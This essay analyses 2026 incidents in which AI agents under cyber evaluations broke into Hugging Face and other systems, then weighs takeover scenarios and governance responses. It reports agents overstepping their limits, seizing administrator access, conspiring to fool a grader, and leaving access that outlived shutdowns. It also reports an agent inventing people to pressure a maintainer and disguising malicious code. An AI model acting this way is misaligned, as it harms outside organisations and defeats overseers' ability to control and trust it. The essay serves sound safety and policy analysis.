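OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a particular software weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and it switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

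Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written after six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated grader would read their records and fail them for not using the intended method. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool the grader.

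Some agents thought they might find clues about the grader at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack. They got into parts of the company's internal systems and copied private code and data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The check they were worried about did not exist, and they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. These counts are rough because AI systems produced them and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

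### The British test and OpenAI's pauses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

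It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and blocked the evaluation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by Fortune, OpenAI later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, and also suspended training of its most advanced systems.

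California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Most of these incidents may not have been successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

### How unusual the tests were

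Agents in both tests had instructions to hack something and ran with safeguards off, and OpenAI let some of its agents run for days. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about laboratories, where developers often train and test new models without these protections.

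It is also hard to say how common the behaviour was. More than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, but only about 1,200 agents ever used the board, which is 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000. Many of the others may never have found it, so neither figure shows what a typical agent would have done given the choice.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents what they must not do there. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led them to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. There is less doubt about what the agents at OpenAI understood. Many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope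 of their task and attacked it anyway.

### An early takeover attempt

People who expect a takeover often argue that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power. The attack fits this argument well. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but 66 of the 100 that Wijk and colleagues sampled had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. A search of the records of about 1,300 agents found at most six that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

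Carlsmith's account of when a system will try to take over also helps to explain why the agents went so far. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that OpenAI's test gave an agent the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. In Carlsmith's terms, the peaceful option B was worth no more than a failed attempt F. If B equals F, the condition for making an attempt simplifies to p(S − F) > I. Any chance of success is then enough, unless the agent dislikes the act itself (I). That dislike seems to have been weak. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

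The incidents fit this reading poorly because the agents showed little interest in power once it stopped helping with the test. One of the main coordinators apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after its helpers found no connection to the test's software. At least a fifth of the agents wanted to tamper with their own records, but they were trying to fool the grader and said so in reasoning that people could read. Bostrom's treacherous system would have behaved well and waited. Someone could reply that AI systems will show the tendency before they learn patience. That may be true, but if good behaviour is also treated as a sign of a coming takeover, no behaviour could be evidence against it.

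The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is uncertain. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the attack, to read the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

The evidence of a takeover attempt would be much stronger if agents kept seeking control after they had passed, or if they behaved well only when they thought people were watching. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future inquiries to examine this, according to The Decoder.

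### A revolt without demands

The agents created a kind of authority of their own. They assigned one another work, placed holds on shared tools and vetoed each other's plans. Some took their concerns to the message board rather than a human. Many also risked their own chances of passing by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. One volunteer was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Taking such risks for one another is a little like the Mamluks' loyalty to their comrades, although OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

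The agents were trying to get a passing grade from the people who had set the test, and they never asked for freedom or tried to get it. They were like students who break into an office to find out how their exam will be marked. Unlike a self-sovereign AI, they stayed on OpenAI's machines and did not look for computers of their own. They did take over an outside customer's rented computing environment, but they used it to reach the internet and launch the attack. They were also willing to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a fight for survival.

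The revolt model is more useful for understanding what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. In the British test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Switching off an agent therefore does not necessarily stop the activity it started. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

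A revolt would look more plausible if agents moved copies of themselves to other computers, paid for their own computing, or resisted shutdown when they had nothing left to gain from the task.

The coup model fits the events worst, since there is no sign that a person ordered the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the agents easily took orders from one another, which is relevant to the risk of a coup. For most of the period, nothing on the board proved who had sent a message, and one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. A person who got access to the board might have been able to direct hundreds of agents.

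### Delegation and missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving one another messages. Later that month, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. The staff on duty decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **4 July:** Agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. Investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.
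- **7 July:** OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations. The new message board appeared the next day.

The 2026 incidents look a lot like gradual disempowerment on a small scale. People let the agents do more than anyone could follow, though nobody decided to give up control of them. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the agents for probing their surroundings in ways it never intended. Even the investigation depended on delegation, because there were more than a thousand very long records, too many for people to read in six days.

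Competition was less clearly to blame. Financiarul describes an industry in which safety checks compete with release dates and AI models do much of the monitoring. But OpenAI's technical report doesn't show that anyone kept a test running to meet a deadline. AISI has no competing products to release, yet it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Ordinary inattention could explain both cases.

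OpenAI's pauses also count against the idea that people had already lost the ability to turn back. The company gave up a valuable research model within days and later shelved a release. But the pauses were temporary, and OpenAI has since published safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best evidence for this reading would be internal records showing that staff wanted to stop a run and managers refused because of a competitor. Such records might come out in the California lawsuit. Shorter and shorter pauses would also support this reading if they shortened because the company had come to rely more on its agents.

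### An ordinary security failure

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment. Much of the evidence supports him. Many agents shared the same credentials, working Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the public internet, and staff did not act on early alerts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The British case ended well because a reviewer rejected suspicious code. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of least privilege would have helped in both cases.

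But a weakness in ordinary software does nothing until somebody exploits it. Here the software under test looked for weaknesses itself, found some that nobody knew about, and told other agents how to use them. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because better isolation could have stopped these agents, and agents with better motives would not have tested it.

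If security was the main problem, incidents should become rare once laboratories isolate their agents properly, even if training stays the same. California's account of 20 September is early evidence against this. California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI supposedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. The escape suggests that better isolation was not enough, while the two-hour delay was an ordinary failure. A more important test is whether agents with normal safeguards start doing such things in everyday use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of that so far.

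## Governance measures tested against each model

Within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, six American technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord, California had new laws on AI auditors, and the head of Anthropic had twice called for slower AI progress. Whether such measures help depends on how people would lose control. A limit that stops a runaway research loop might do nothing to prevent a coup, and a government project that ends a race between companies might make a coup easier. Similar doubts apply to outside audits, registered identities for AI agents, legal rights for AI, and rules that keep people in decisions.

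### Limits on the pace of automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they turned to the government because they thought no company or country could slow progress alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the laboratories, which increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary,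 but any laboratory that slows down alone falls behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

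Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how an advanced system might go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) gives the details:

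1. Companies would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Safety work would be exempt.
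5. Authorities could stop the training or use of a very capable model that did not meet safety standards.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January.

Ord lists other ways to restrict self-improvement, including careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some methods. A monthly limit requires measuring capability accurately, which is hard, whereas a regulator enforcing a waiting period mainly needs to know when training ended and what the model did afterwards.

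The wait lengthens the generation time in Ord's model. Suppose each round doubles capability and a company needs 90 days to build a successor. Without a wait, capability grows about 17-fold in a year. A 14-day wait reduces this to about 11-fold, and a 90-day wait to about 4-fold. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, capability grows about 13-fold in a year with a 90-day wait, but about 38,000-fold with a 14-day wait. Anthropic's trial is therefore useful practice, but it would only weakly limit growth in a real intelligence explosion.

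This calculation slightly overstates the measure's effect, because the previous model can keep doing research during the wait. A company could also improve one model in many small steps and claim that none of them counted as a new frontier model. A wait also limits only how often the loop repeats, so it doesn't cap the progress made in each cycle.

Delays of this kind have some theoretical support. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulates agents that make discoveries by testing ideas. When tests were quick and purely digital, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible discoveries needed authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times faster. A clever agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so a fixed delay takes up more of its total time. The paper uses this result to argue for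 controls on what AI may do. Its simulation is much simpler than a real laboratory, but the same reasoning favours a compulsory wait over a general appeal for caution.

The politics are less promising. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four versions of a pause. The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause together, and in the third, they let one auditor test all their models. In the fourth, the law requires them to run tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. By December 2026 companies had got no further than voluntary pauses. Amodei's second step might be illegal without government help, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and also quotes the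 Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Democratic congressman Ro Khanna went further and called for a ban on self-improving AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban that every country obeyed would prevent an intelligence explosion. But it would need at least as much verification as a waiting period, and countries would have a stronger reason to cheat because they would be giving up more.

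How a slowdown affects the risk of a coup depends on what slows down. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would add to the exclusive access for company insiders that Davidson and colleagues warn about, while limiting internal use would narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else.

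### One central project

A government could also end the race between companies by merging them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a single project under direct government control. It suggests that the American president might be able to create one with the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere by directing chips to the project.

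A central project would appeal to someone worried about an intelligence explosion because its managers could stop for six months without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and they would have only one set of model weights to protect. But the project would also combine the chips of several laboratories, which could speed up research, since chips for experiments may be the main bottleneck. Other countries might also respond with crash programmes of their own, giving the managers more reason to hurry.

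An international project would remove that second problem if all the leading countries joined. No proposal in 2026 went that far. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification. These are first steps towards a joint speed limit, and they would be useful even if no joint project followed.

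The White House has moved away from central control. In October it created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days, but it left the companies to regulate themselves.

### Audits and evaluators

An auditor checks at intervals whether a company's safety controls work, while an embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can watch a model during training. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

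Most binding American rules on AI are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI earned that much about every 13 minutes at its August rate of revenue. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* counts it among existing requirements.

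Illinois requires safety audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. California's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors. This should make it harder for a company to hire a lenient auditor, but validating auditors does not by itself require developers to use them. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

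Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law as AI develops. For now nobody can enforce the four promises, and none of them limits the pace of research.

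| Measure | What it involves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and test results | State law from January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit law | Safety audits | State law |
| California's 2026 laws | Validation of AI auditors | State law |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
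| Federal order of June 2026 | Government review before release | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Delay before research use | One company's own rule |
| Amodei's five principles | Includes a wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk management and outside evaluation | Before Congress |

The toughest federal action of the year came under export-control law. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. The government can evidently stop a release, but these actions did not limit what the companies did with their models internally, where an intelligence explosion or a secret loyalty would begin.

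Audits also need a standard to check against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules actually form a sequence, in which audits and evaluations depend on steps that the blueprint leaves out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes a similar gap in the accord, which names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

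In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that written risk assessments can bind a company that wants to get around them. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He supports embedded evaluators but reports that laboratories have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness because an evaluator who can't see the training data is unlikely to find a hidden loyalty, and one who can't see the logs won't know whether people still check what the agents do.

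Even a well-informed evaluator can only report a problem. An evaluator who discovered an intelligence explosion under way would depend on the company to stop it, unless a government agency had the power to intervene. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Congressman Ted Lieu later asked him to certify that Anthropic could switch off its models and agents, now and in the future.

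To prevent a coup, evaluators must be able to report to someone who can overrule the people in charge. Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which might restrain a chief executive acting alone but not a board that supported him. Government evaluators would also need a way to report to a court or legislature, in case the head of state was plotting the coup. Today's audits would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. They test whether a model can hack a power station, for example, but not whether a ministry still understands the rules it enforces.

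### Identities, rights and human decisions

Registered identities are most useful against AI agents that operate on the internet without an owner, provided that companies refuse to rent computing power to unregistered agents. They would do little about an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, where the company already knows, or should know, whose agents are whose. A registry could also record how much money AI agents spend, which would help to measure human influence. But whoever controlled the registry could cut off a political opponent's agents, so anyone attempting a coup would want to seize it.

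Contract and property rights would give AI systems of roughly human ability a reason to trade instead of revolting. These rights would do nothing to slow an intelligence explosion, and they could let a system planning a takeover buy what it needed legally. Their effect on coups is uncertain. A system that could not be deleted for disobedience might be more willing to refuse a dictator's orders, but one that expected him to respect its property might help him.

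Rules that keep people involved in decisions address gradual disempowerment most directly. They would also obstruct a coup if several people with separate loyalties had to agree. In an AI laboratory, they could slow the research loop as long as people understood what they were approving. They offer less protection against a superintelligence that can deceive the person approving a decision.

The table assumes that people obey each measure and that it works as designed.

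| Measure | Explosion or sudden takeover | Coup | Gradual or lawful displacement | Revolt or self-sovereign AI | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower automated research | Helps | Helps if insiders must wait too | Does little unless people use the time | Delays the problem | Little benefit, modest cost |
| One central project | Could help or harm | Harms | Harms if the state needs its citizens less | Easier containment, but one flaw affects every copy | Harms |
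| Audits and embedded evaluators | Help if someone can act on the findings | Help if findings reach outsiders | Do little as now designed | Help to spot early signs | Help |
| Registered agents | Do little | Trace plotters, but empower the registrar | Help to measure the change | Help if hosts enforce them | Some help against fraud |
| Rights for AI | Do little, or fund a takeover | Uncertain | Harm | Help while AI is roughly human-level | Confuse liability |
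| Human decisions | Help early on | Help if several people must agree | Help | Help to limit what agents can do | Help where stakes are high |

### When a remedy for one danger feeds another

The case for a central project depends on how much it would reduce the chance of an AI takeover compared with how much it would raise the chance of a coup. Suppose a central project would cut the chance of a takeover from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. If a coup would be just as bad, the project is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a coup by less than 4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, but many arguments for centralisation show only that a race is dangerous, and the comparison shows why that isn't enough.

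Giving separate institutions control of the chips, the weights and the authority to deploy could reduce the conflict, because no single director could act alone. Each added veto makes the project slower and more like the system of competing institutions it replaced, though slowness may be an advantage here. Keeping the institutions separate would be difficult in an emergency. A government that believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence would be tempted to put one person in charge.

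Rights for AI systems do the most good when the systems are strong enough to resist but could still lose, and the most harm later, when the systems' wealth outgrows that of humans. If humans granted rights now and planned to withdraw them once AI systems became too rich, a system that foresaw this would have much the same reason to strike first as a system with no rights. A cap on the systems' assets, publicly known from the start, would be more honest and perhaps more stable, but it would also give a system less to gain from peace.

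Spreading access to powerful AI makes it harder for a small group to gain an overwhelming advantage. But if developers do this by publishing a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that earns enough to fund itself and that nobody controls. Developers could instead let many people use the model on computers the developer controls. The developer could then shut down a dangerous copy, but it could also cut off its critics' access. A reasonable compromise would be to have several independent companies run each important model under common rules for suspending an agent. This would not stop a determined state or a thief who had copied the weights, and each additional host would increase the risk of theft.

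A slowdown does not conflict with efforts to preserve human influence, but it does little to help them by itself. If all frontier research stopped for a year and American firms kept adopting AI at the recent rate, another 6 per cent of them would start using existing models, and many current users would hand over more of their work. Amodei's plans for the extra time are mostly technical, such as better alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. He also mentions public deliberation, but does not say who would organise it. A year would be long enough to begin counting how often people overrule AI advice, or to decide which government decisions must stay with officials who could still make them without AI. If nobody did either, people would be more dependent on AI at the end of the pause than at the start.

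### Does a gradual model make people complacent?

The gradual model could make continued AI development easier to accept. If people don't expect any single system to seize the world, they won't see any one training run as worth stopping. Each new AI system brings visible benefits, while people lose influence slowly, over decades and millions of decisions. Politicians can always say that there will be time to correct mistakes later. On this view, people who talk about gradual disempowerment help the AI companies, even if they don't intend to.

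The gradual model need not encourage complacency. If the chance to correct mistakes may pass without anyone noticing, as the model holds, there is good reason to act early, while workers can still strike and officials still understand their own ministries. The taxes and limits that Kulveit and colleagues propose would restrict the industry more than most audit laws do. Even if the forecast did encourage complacency, that would have no bearing on whether it is true.

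Models of a sudden transition can justify continued development just as well. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who expects one project to win everything has a reason to make sure it is the right one. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it is in front, but admits that being in front also accelerates the field. thezvi complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely and promises to stop if it can't, but doesn't explain how he would find out. That complaint applies whether the expected danger is sudden or slow.

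Still, the worry about complacency is partly justified, because "gradual" describes how control is lost, but people easily take it to mean that plenty of time is left. Advocates of the gradual model could guard against this by stating in advance which observations would make them support a halt.

### The cost if AI is normal technology

Embedded evaluators, incident reports and a requirement that several people approve the most dangerous actions would help under most of the models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these measures would also have fairly small downsides. Companies would pay for evaluators and risk some leaks of trade secrets, but they would get the kind of auditing that Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend for ordinary safety reasons.

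Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the drawbacks would be greater. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Size thresholds partly address the first objection. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can grow for a long time before they apply. The second objection is harder to answer and is another reason to let courts review an order to block a model.

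Under the normal-technology view, a waiting period would do less harm than its opponents suggest. If hospitals and factories take decades to reorganise around AI, starting a research model 90 days late will hardly affect them. The waits do add up, and ten in a row would take about two and a half years. People who expect AI to transform medicine quickly have more to lose from delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But most of the forecasts that make delay so harmful also make an intelligence explosion plausible.

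Identity rules would burden small developers and could erode online privacy, though a registry limited to agents that handle money would do less damage. Requiring a person to approve every decision would waste much of AI's value in routine work. Approval makes more sense where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as in decisions to use force or cancel someone's benefits. AI rights would bring almost no benefit if AI remains a tool, and they would make liability harder to assign.

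A central project would be the most damaging mistake because it would remove the competition that brings better and cheaper products. It would also be the hardest to undo. A legislature can repeal an audit law quickly, but splitting up a project that had absorbed the country's best chips and researchers would take years, and the people running it would have strong reasons to resist.
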